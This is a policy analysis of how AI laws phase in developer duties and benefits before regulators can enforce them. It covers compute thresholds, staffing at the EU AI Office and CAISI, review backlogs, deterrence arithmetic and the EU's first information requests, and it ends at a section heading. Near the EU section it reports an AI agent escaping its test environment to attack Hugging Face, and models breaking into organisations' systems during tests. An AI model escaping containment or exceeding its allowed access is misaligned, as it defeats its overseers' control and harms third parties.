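# Phasing in obligations and benefits for AI developers before regulators can enforce them

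## What is being put in order, and why enforcement comes late

Sequencing in AI regulation is the order in which the parts of a legal regime take effect: when developers must start complying, when officials may start checking, and when the state provides any benefits it promised in return. Most of the relevant laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Governments have often imposed duties on these companies, or given them benefits, before the responsible agency had enforcement capacity. Enforcement capacity means the legal powers, staff, information, technical tools and usable penalties a regulator needs to find and correct violations.

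### Duties, permissions and benefits

A duty is something the law requires of a developer. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that reached the US Congress in July 2026, would require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, undergo an independent audit every year and report serious incidents, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). A permission, or licence, is government approval that a developer needs before it can lawfully do something. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes how this could work for AI, with Microsoft holding a licence for its data centre and OpenAI applying for one licence to train a model there and another to release it. A benefit is something of value that the government gives a firm, such as access to chips or protection from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act would also give developers a benefit by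 stopping US states from placing new obligations on them in the areas it covers.

The categories overlap, since an export licence for AI chips is a permission for the seller and a benefit to the buyer. The distinction still matters because a shortage of enforcement capacity causes a different problem in each. If a regulator cannot check whether firms are meeting a duty, they carry on working and breaches go unnoticed. If it cannot assess licence applications, it must either let them pile up or approve them without proper review. If it cannot check whether a firm is meeting the conditions of a benefit, the firm can break them while keeping the chips or legal protection it has already received, and the state may be unable to take these back.

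### Four dates in the life of a rule

Four dates matter for enforcing a law, and they can be years apart, although people often speak of a single day when it "comes into force." The table lists these dates for an invented regulator with 40 technical staff and ten covered developers.

| Date | What changes | Invented regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | The legislature passes the law | January 2027 |
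| Start of the duty | Developers must publish safety plans | January 2028 |
| Start of legal powers | The regulator may demand documents and impose fines | January 2029 |
| Working enforcement | The 40 staff are in post, with test methods they can defend in court | January 2030 |

In the invented case, the gap between the start of the duty and working enforcement is two years, and each year has a different cause. In 2028 the regulator has no legal power to demand a document, which the legislature could have fixed by writing an earlier date into the law. In 2029 the regulator has that power but employs nobody who can judge the document, and changing the date would not fix that.

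Statutes usually state the first three dates. In the EU, for example, the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the power to fine them began in August 2026. The European Commission (2025) explained this timetable in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. No statute gives the date of working enforcement, so outsiders can only infer it from hiring, published methods and actual cases. That date may also differ between duties. An official can see on the first day whether a company has published a safety plan, but may need years of preparation to find out whether the tests described in the plan were any good.

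A duty is legally binding even before regulators can enforce it. The Commission said explicitly that the year without enforcement powers did not suspend the obligations, and a company that ignores a duty during the gap may have to answer for it once the powers begin. For a benefit, the gap that matters starts when the firm receives it and ends when someone can verify that the firm deserves it.

### Why laws count training compute

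Before a regulator can check anyone, the law has to say who is covered. Most frontier AI laws and bills do this with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which duties apply. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) compares these thresholds with the one in American banking law, where $250 billion in assets brings a bank under closer supervision. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, as does an earlier bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

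*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* sets out several advantages of compute for legislators. It rises with capability, though unevenly. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and an outsider can in principle verify it afterwards. Large amounts cost many millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

For an ordinary large language model the estimate takes one line:

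C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. The European Commission gives the formula in its guidelines, with P in place of N.

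Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 3.6 times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the one in the United States bills, so the model would trigger duties only under the EU rules. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent, here about 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25, and any figure in that range gives the same result. The invented model is close in scale to Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates at 3.8 × 10^25.

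The guidelines also allow compute to be calculated from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that peak they reached. With the Commission's example figures for an Nvidia H100 chip (989 trillion operations a second at peak, 50 percent utilisation), the run above needs about 20 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for twelve weeks. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so a regulator could ask for the invoice, but it would not show utilisation. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 15 to 35 percent utilisation for the main phase of training. At 15 percent, the same 20 million chip-hours come to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, barely over the EU line. Compute is about the easiest quantity in the field to check, but checking it still depends partly on the utilisation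 figure, which the developer holds.

### What the threshold leaves out

*The Closing Window* (2026) says training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Much of the evidence against thresholds concerns whether smaller models are safe.

GPT-5 is the clearest example of a leading model that a compute threshold may have missed. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet it did better at many useful tasks, such as coding. The gain came from post-training, the further training that follows the main run. Epoch roughly estimates that new methods for teaching models to reason let a developer use about a tenth of the compute in the main run for the same performance. It also estimates that GPT-4.5 took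 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If both estimates of training compute are right, GPT-5 fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the American bills, although it was a leading model when it came out in August 2025. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again, so GPT-5 is better evidence that a threshold can miss a leading model than that it usually will.

Capability can also come from inference, the computation a model uses when it answers a question. A developer or user can have the model reason for longer, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives illustrative figures in which a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered in a single pass needs only 10^24, a tenth of the EU threshold, with heavy use of inference. None of the regimes Ansari compared attaches a duty to inference.

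Some dangerous models are small because their subject is narrow. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers modified to search for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. It produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, tried to cover such models with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for those trained mainly on biological sequences, but it is hard to verify what share of a training set is biological.

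Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which algorithmic progress was equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. The invented timetable above has three years between adoption and working enforcement, enough for four doublings. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP when the legislature voted would take about 6 × 10^23 by the time regulators could enforce the law. This is a reason to lower thresholds over time, but the summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions only a power to raise them.

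There is also a case for raising the thresholds, since developers keep using more compute. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed threshold can therefore miss capable small models while covering large ones that are no longer remarkable.

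*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) concludes that recent events have undermined the assumption behind nearly every major AI regulation, that ever larger training runs are the main source of new capability. Compute is still a usable first filter for an agency that cannot yet test what models can do. Such tests are the obvious replacement and track risk more closely, but there is no standard test, the result comes only after the developer has paid for the model, and an evaluator has room to shape the result. Once the filter catches a model, however, the agency can learn little from compute about what to do with it.

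### Why enforcement capacity lags

Hiring is slow because the people a regulator needs mostly work elsewhere. Smith observed in 2024 that industry and academia had expertise in machine learning that the federal government lacked. Even incident reporting requires staff to read the reports and follow them up. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. The invented regulator has 40 staff, or four for each of its ten developers, but if those developers accounted for all the models in Epoch's projection, the number of models per employee would rise from less than one in 2027 to five in 2030.

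Regulators also lack standards, and they will struggle to penalise a company for a poor safety test when nobody has agreed on what a good one is. The European Commission described the EU's code of practice for developers as a temporary tool until formal standards exist, and warned that outside evaluators might at first use inconsistent methods. Regulators can't build the capacity to enforce alone, because it also depends on standards bodies and a market of competent testers.

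Secrecy is another reason enforcement comes late. In a list from about mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. Where developers had disclosed too little, Epoch inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that missed the true value by a factor of 2.2 on average. An agency with the power to demand records can do much better, but until it gets that power it knows roughly what the public knows.

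Technical change makes each of these problems harder. An evaluation method that suits this year's models may be out of date by the time the standard appears, and the agency is still trying to hire the specialists who could revise it. Smith thought speed might be the most important attribute of an AI regulator. Ordinary rule-making is slow, and even the short deadlines in the FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for the first rules.

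### Waiting or acting early

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

Impatient reformers tend to underrate the case for waiting. A duty that nobody can check burdens most the firms that take it seriously, and may give the public false assurance. Smith, who favoured licensing, warned that overbroad rules could entrench a few powerful companies. Early decisions about design and governance also constrain later ones, as Bommasani and colleagues show from the history of the internet.

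That history also supports imposing some duties early, since a technology developed without safety requirements is harder to change afterwards. An agency that postpones all duties until it is ready to enforce them might never become ready, because part of what it lacks is information that developers may not supply until they are required to. Incident reports, for example, can alert officials to harms that nobody had thought to list in advance.

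So the case for moving early looks strongest for cheap duties that generate information, and weakest for benefits. A legislature can amend a reporting form that turns out to be useless, but it cannot easily recover advanced chips that have left the country, or make up for state laws that went unwritten while a national statute forbade them. The difference is one of degree, because duties gain defenders too. Once companies have built departments around an audit rule and auditors earn their living from it, the rule becomes harder to repeal, whether or not it ever made a model safer.

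## Working out what the regulator can check

A legislator who wants to start with duties that are informative and easy to check has to know which ones they are, and the wording of a bill seldom makes that clear. A single sentence can require developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, although publication is far easier to check than compliance.

### A checklist of duties

A drafting team can sort this out before it fixes any dates, by working through each proposed duty in five steps.

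1. Split the duty into claims that could turn out to be false. A duty to publish and follow an adequate safety plan contains three: the plan exists, the company does what it promises, and the promises are good enough.
2. For each claim, write down what evidence would expose a breach and who holds it.
3. Find the easiest way for an official to get that evidence: a public website, documents on request, access to the model with skilled evaluators, or measurement of hardware.
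4. Enter the legal powers, staff time and tools this takes, and mark whatever the regulator does not yet have.
5. Write down what would still be unknown after a successful check.

Legal powers belong on the list because, although anyone can read a website, a regulator usually needs statutory authority to obtain the other kinds of evidence. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes how the EU AI Act separates these powers. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, has one power to demand documents and another to evaluate a model, which includes access to source code. With only the first power, even an agency with excellent evaluators could evaluate only documents.

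The table applies the steps to four common duties.

| Duty | Easiest useful check | What it takes | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Public website | A list of covered companies and required contents | Whether the company follows the plan |
| Report serious incidents | Documents on request | A definition of an incident, a deadline, staff to follow up | Incidents the company missed or hid |
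| Test for dangerous capabilities | Model access and skilled evaluators | Agreed methods, specialists, secure computers | Abilities the tests failed to draw out |
| Report training compute | Documents now, hardware measurement later | Cloud billing records, eventually meters on chips | Training runs the company did not disclose |

### Safety plans and incident reports

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined what each provision of the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 would need in order to work. Khan found that publication duties would be the quickest to set up, because Congress could copy existing templates, including the plans that the large labs already publish and the disclosure rules in California's frontier AI law, SB 53. A missing document is also easy to spot. In August 2026, the AI Office sent some of its first information requests to more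 than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

It is harder to check whether a published document is complete. Under OpenAI's proposal, the developer would write the plan, write the report on it, and decide what to black out as a trade secret or a security risk. Khan points out that an annual audit would not help much, because the auditor would test whether the company followed its own plan and would not examine the redactions. She proposes a fixed list of contents, a filing schedule, someone to settle disputes over redactions, and a confidential copy of the full text for the regulator. The regulator would then have to request documents as well as read the developer's public website, but it would still not need evaluators.

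Incident reporting requires a definition of an incident, which can be hard to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022, and Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies had to report. "Dangerous model behaviour" could be just as hard to define. The agency could get more trivial reports than it can handle if the definition is too broad, or miss serious incidents if it is too narrow.

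Even with a good definition, a regulator learns little when a company reports nothing, because the company may be safe, may not be looking for problems, or may be hiding them. Officials therefore need a source of information that the company does not control. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a complaint form for the public, a confidential channel for people who work with AI companies, and another channel for businesses that build on the companies' models. Such channels cost little compared with a team of evaluators, although someone still has to investigate the tips.

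None of this works well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. The developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers, so it has few incidents to report even if many occur.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something like break into a secure network or guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A regulator can demand a written report of the developer's results and confirm that the tests took place. But someone has to run tests on the model itself to find out whether the results are right.

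Model tests alone are not enough either. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the US advocacy group ARI, would have the government both test models and inspect developers' safety practices. Tests can show that a model crossed a danger threshold in the developer's own plan and the developer did nothing. Inspections can show that the developer never ran the tests it had promised. ARI bases its proposal for inspections on the Federal Reserve, which keeps standing teams of supervisors for the largest banks.

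Staff are the main cost of evaluating a model. Khan observes that running a finished model takes far less computing than training one, while the specialists who can evaluate it command industry salaries. Some tests also need classified computers and information. The US government holds secret material on biological and nuclear weapons, but agencies lack the clearances and channels to share it with evaluators.

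Khan finds no accepted way to measure two of the risks that OpenAI's proposal covers: loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Until someone develops a test, agency staff can check only that a developer described how it assessed these risks. If a statute requires more than that description, the agency will not be able to enforce the requirement.

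An agency can download an open-weight model without asking the developer, which makes capability testing easier, but not incident reporting. NIST says its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for evaluating advanced AI, has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

### Why compute figures are still self-reported

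Training compute determines which developers a law covers, so a false figure could let a company escape every other duty on the list. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the UK had all relied on developers' own figures. None had an independent technical way to confirm that a figure was accurate or that a company had disclosed all its training runs. They also could not tell whether a company had stayed under a threshold by splitting a run across several jurisdictions or by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

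The main reason is that nobody has built a meter that a regulator could trust. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close each was to use. Cloud providers' records are available now, since they already log chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network traffic for billing. But each provider's records cover only its own business, not chips that a developer owns. Software can also recognise AI training from its patterns of power and network use, with 95 percent accuracy in one set of tests, but researchers have not systematically tested it against a company that disguises its work. A building's electricity meter can show that something large is running, but not what it is.

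The regulator could count operations on the chip. Nvidia's H100 already contains counters that do this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that a tamper-resistant meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. If that work began when the hypothetical regulator's law passed in January 2027, the meters would be in general use between mid-2032 and early 2035.

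For now, then, compute can be grouped with the documents. A regulator can compare the developer's figure with cloud invoices and with the estimate based on the model's size and training data, and a company that lied would have to make all three agree to avoid being caught. Precision matters only near the threshold, so officials can focus on companies that report figures just below it.

### Staff at the AI Office and CAISI

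Published figures for the EU AI Office's staff in mid-2026 range from 35 to 145, mainly because they cover different groups. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes a Commission official who put the whole office at 145 people in six teams. The regulation and compliance team had 34 people, and the AI safety team, which supervises the most capable models, had 38.

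Most of the smaller figures appear to describe that safety team. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report that draws on Politico, gave 37. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that a Commission vice-president had earlier told the European Parliament that the team had more than 40. Chloé Touzet of the AI-risk non-profit SaferAI told Soares that about 35 people worked on enforcement. About 36 is a fair working figure for staff working on the most capable models. Adding the compliance team brings the total to about 71, the figure in Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

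Reports of new staff need similar care. The Commission had only proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, dependent on the EU's 2027 budget, when the news agency AP wrote that the office was expanding with 38 more people who would begin monitoring companies. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications until September for about 40 contract posts to be filled over 2027, which are probably the same posts. Some are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so the number of evaluators would grow by fewer than 38. Bertuzzi's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (2025) reported an earlier plan for 53 extra staff. That plan covered a wider range of work, and adding the 53 to the 38 would risk counting some posts twice.

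Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish news report, says the work will probably take more than 150 people. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Both figures refer to supervisors. The office has 145 staff, of whom 36 are supervisors, or about 71 on the broader count. If the Commission filled every new post, the two teams would have about 110 people.

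The advertised posts may be difficult to fill. The safety team had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal, and cannot match private salaries. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told the same outlet that the Commission needed to offer competitive pay and secure contracts. The advertised contracts last one year and can be extended to six years in total. The UK's AI Security Institute also competes for staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found from public profiles that at least two of the AI Office's staff moved there in 2025.

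The clearest evidence about what CAISI can check is its operating budget, which the think tank IFP puts at $15 million and considers too little for the tasks the Trump administration has given it. If we assume for illustration that one specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, the entire budget would pay for 50 specialists and leave nothing for computers. FedScoop reported that Representative Jay Obernolte proposed raising the budget to $100 million in July 2026 but withdrew the amendment because it was not yet possible to know exactly what CAISI would need. A list of CAISI's duties, with the staff time needed for each, would have given Congress at least a first estimate. More money would not guarantee more influence, since CAISI was only peripherally involved in the government's 2026 decisions on which models to hold back, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency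 we need*.

### When the reviewer runs out of time

A staff shortage does the most damage where the law sets a deadline for reviews. OpenAI's proposal would eventually require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

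Khan objects that such a check constrains developers only as far as the evaluator has the capacity to carry it out. CAISI would examine every model if it were fully staffed, but would let models through unexamined if it were overloaded. The requirement would therefore be weakest during a rush of new releases.

The size of the problem is easy to estimate for the invented regulator. Suppose its ten developers release four models each a year, and a proper review takes 48 person-weeks, such as six people for eight weeks. Forty releases then need:

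40 × 48 = 1,920 person-weeks

The regulator has 40 technical staff who each work 44 weeks a year and spend half their time on reviews. They supply:

40 × 44 × 0.5 = 880 person-weeks

Dividing 880 by 48 gives 18 complete reviews. Under OpenAI's rule, the other 22 models would be released without a review. The regulator would need 88 staff to review all 40 models in the same way.

The annual average also overstates how many models the regulator can review, because releases do not arrive evenly. If staff spend half their time on reviews, about 20 people are available in any week, enough for three teams of six. If four developers submit models in the same week and the deadline is eight weeks, one model will go unreviewed. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could submit its model when the teams were busy.

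Khan suggests replacing automatic release with a limited extension. That would help in busy weeks but wouldn't fix the yearly shortfall, because a regulator that completes 18 reviews a year can't keep up with 40 releases. Reducing the amount of review would help more. OpenAI's proposal calls for thresholds that decide when a new version of a model needs a fresh evaluation. If the invented regulator gave one release from each developer the full 48 person-weeks, it would use 480 and have 400 left for the other 30 releases, or about 13 each. It could then examine all 40, provided someone could reliably judge which updates were minor.

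A reasonable argument for allowing release when the deadline passes is that a government could otherwise block a product indefinitely by understaffing the evaluator, even though Congress never gave it the power to ban anything. Khan accepts that preventing a single government censor from controlling releases is a legitimate aim. The opposite rule, which bars release until the review is finished, would bind developers fully on paper. But at 18 reviews a year, the hypothetical regulator would need more than two years to clear one year's releases, and it would soon face pressure to cut the reviews short. With too few evaluators, either safety or speed will suffer, and the legislature can decide which.

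### Government or private assessors

Private assessors could do some of this work. Governments already use them where there are too many assessments for officials to handle, as in the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use. Khan doubts that frontier AI needs that many assessments yet. She argues that with about five leading developers in the United States, government assessors might be quicker to set up than a new private industry. They would also be more independent than a firm paid by the company it examines, and would have better access to the classified information that some tests need.

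The argument depends on whether one counts developers or releases. Ten developers sounds manageable for a government team, but 40 releases was more than twice what the hypothetical regulator could review. Khan acknowledges that new versions and internal uses of models could multiply the work and make a mixture of public and private assessors reasonable.

ARI also proposes that the government do the assessments at first and that private verifiers join later. It expects the government to keep the necessary expertise but to run short of time. Independent verifiers approved by the government would begin work in an area of risk only after an official had certified that enough of them were available. They could check whether a developer followed its plan, but the government would always judge whether the plan was good enough. To make verifiers less dependent on the developers they check, fees would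 pass through a fund that the regulator controls, verifiers would rotate, and no developer could supply more than a set share of a verifier's income.

Officials would still have to spend time on the private reviews. Suppose the invented regulator rechecks a tenth of the work in each one, which takes 4.8 person-weeks. Within its 880 person-weeks, it could then do 15 reviews itself and supervise 25 private ones. All 40 models would get a review, but the government would do three fewer itself. The private firms would need another 1,200 person-weeks and would have to hire from the same small pool of specialists. Because they can pay more than a government agency, they may bring some new specialists into the work, but they may also hire some away from the regulator.

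### The chance of being caught

A regulator does not have to examine every company for a rule to work, as long as breaking it is a bad bet. In its simplest form, the condition for deterrence is:

p × F > S

Here p is the chance that the regulator catches a violation and imposes a fine that is upheld, F is the size of the fine, and S is what the company saves by violating the rule. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A hypothetical company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. If it would save €30 million by skipping safety tests, p must exceed 30 ÷ 600, or 5 percent, for the expected fine to be larger than the savings.

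The invented regulator could manage that despite its shortage of staff. If it chose its 18 reviews at random from the 40 releases, each release would have a 45 percent chance of review. Suppose a review uncovers a violation half the time, and half of those findings lead to a fine that survives in court. The overall chance is 0.45 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 11 percent, more than double what deterrence requires. This result depends on random selection, because if the regulator reviewed models in order of arrival, a company that knew the teams were busy could reduce its chance of being caught to near zero.

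The result also depends on the regulator imposing the maximum fine, which it may not do. If the fine were €150 million, the chance of being caught would have to rise to 20 percent to deter the company, and the hypothetical regulator falls short of that. For small companies, even the maximum fine can be too low. A company with a turnover of €200 million could be fined at most €15 million, so it would gain from breaking the rules to save €30 million even if it were certain to be caught. Political pressure can also make a fine less likely. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July 2026, President Trump threatened retaliation. Soares reports that campaigners urged the Commission to use its AI powers with confidence anyway.

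Other costs make violations less attractive than the formula implies. A fine can damage a company's reputation with customers and investors. If the bad publicity cost the invented company another €150 million, the chance of a fine needed to deter it would drop from 5 percent to 4. The AI Office can also order a company to withdraw a model from the market, which might cost more than the fine. People harmed by a model may be able to sue even if the regulator never noticed the violation. How much the threat of lawsuits deters violations depends on liability rules, which are often vague. OpenAI's proposal would preserve liability for severe harms, but Khan notes that it does not specify what standard of care a developer must meet or who could bring a case.

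The formula also assumes that companies weigh the likely fine against what they gain from a breach. A larger fine will do little to prevent breaches that come from carelessness or from an honest belief that the tests were adequate. Nor does the formula account for the harm a breach causes. A company might save €30 million by skipping a test and release a model that causes billions in damage, which neither a fine nor a lawsuit would undo. Random checks and heavy fines are a sensible way to police paperwork and routine testing, but for the few models that might cause a catastrophe, somebody has to finish the review before release.

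## Starting duties before the power to punish: the European Union

The European Union put duties on developers of general-purpose AI models a year before it could fine them for a breach. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many tasks. The AI Act became law in August 2024 and took effect in stages. The European Commission defended the staging as a way to use experience with the first rules when applying the later ones.

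### Three dates for general-purpose models

Developers that released new models in the EU had to comply with their duties from 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines began on 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply (EU Reporter, 2025).

Rival models released within months of each other can therefore be under different rules. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025 and has until August 2027 to make it comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, a few days too late for the exemption.

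Exempting old models makes practical sense, because a developer may not have kept the records that the law now requires. The exemption also does limited harm, because companies replace their leading models every few months and few customers will still depend on an early-2025 model in 2027. But it gives developers a reason to present a new model as an update of an old one, and it makes breaches harder to spot. Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data* reports that the exemption covers the public summary of training data. Someone who finds no summary for a model has to know when the model reached the EU market before calling it a breach.

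### Extra duties above 10^25 FLOP

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish the training-data summary. The developer of a model above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP must also:

- notify the Commission, which it must do as soon as it knows that it is developing such a model;
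- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and intrusion.

When enforcement began, the European Commission said these harms include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A developer that thinks its model does not belong in this group can ask for a reassessment.

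Most of the AI Office's evidence comes from documents that developers write. Companies submit notifications, incident reports, a safety framework and a report on each model through a secure European Commission system. The framework sets out the company's general approach to risk, and the model report describes how the company applied that approach to the model. The AI Office can compare the two without access to the model.

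### The code of practice

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary stopgap until formal standards exist. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs and follows the code can use it to show that it is meeting its legal duties.

The Commission offered companies a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty if they signed the GPAI Code of Practice. According to EUbusiness, it also said the AI Office would work closely with developers in the first year, especially those that had signed. Companies had little time to decide, since the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) appeared on 17 July, sixteen days before the duties began.

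Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's company X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Refusing to sign is not a breach, but a company that refuses has to show in some other way that it complies. This takes effort from the company and staff time at the AI Office, where officials have to assess a method that nobody else uses. X's choice is more surprising, because it accepted the safety chapter, which has the most demanding commitments, but left out the two chapters that apply to every general-purpose model.

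The list of signatories is weak evidence of compliance. Companies signed knowing that the Commission could not fine anyone for twelve months. Signing also doesn't guarantee that a company follows the code, and other companies may follow it without having signed.

### A year of dialogue

During that year the AI Office worked mainly through what it calls technical compliance dialogues. In these, its staff talk with a developer about how it assesses and reduces risk, and press for improvements. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office also received information from developers, and most of the relevant companies had signed the code and were implementing it. The Commission described the dialogues as its first choice for checking compliance and said they would continue, perhaps more intensively, once it could impose fines.

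In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the office's approach in this period as very cooperative. He is a lawyer whose firm represents developers, so he saw the dialogues firsthand, but on the side that benefited from a gentle regulator.

The weakness of this arrangement showed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Members of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on such models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, replied that from August developers would have to comply with requests for information and access to models, as Pisonero Hernández reported. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access. The EU was relying on the company's goodwill,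 because Anthropic could have declined.

Then, in mid-July, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models left the closed environment where OpenAI was testing it and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The Commission's power to fine began within days of that disclosure.

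### The first formal requests

The AI Office first used its new powers on Monday 24 August 2026. Mätzler and Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, both give this date. It fits an interview published on 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which Virkkunen announced the requests for information and said that the Commission had acted that week. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because it falls after the interview. That date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published the following weekend, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes.

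The Commission sent one set of requests, about safety, to developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release. It sent the other set, about copyright and training data, to companies that had not published the required summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

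Reports also disagree about how many companies received each set of questions. Euractiv and Mondaq both say that more than 30 received the questions about training data. But TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, giving "more than 30" as the total for both subjects. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies were asked about safety and about 20 about copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures add up to roughly the spokesman's total, so about 20 is the better estimate for training data. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not publish their names, although Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI,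 Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among them.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that some leading developers received no safety request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The training-data requests went to companies with which informal contact had failed or never started. The year of dialogue seems to have worked with companies that were willing to talk, and the AI Office then used its formal powers on some of the others. That is a sensible use of a small staff. A request therefore shows how little the AI Office knew about a company and is not evidence that the company broke the law.

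These were "simple" requests, the mildest kind. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine. Mondaq puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover, the same as for breaking the main duties, while Christoph puts it at 1 percent. Mondaq's figure matches the Act as the EU adopted it. If the maximum were only 1 percent, a company hiding a serious breach might do better to refuse to answer, unless it expected the Commission to evaluate the model anyway.

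### From requests to possible investigations

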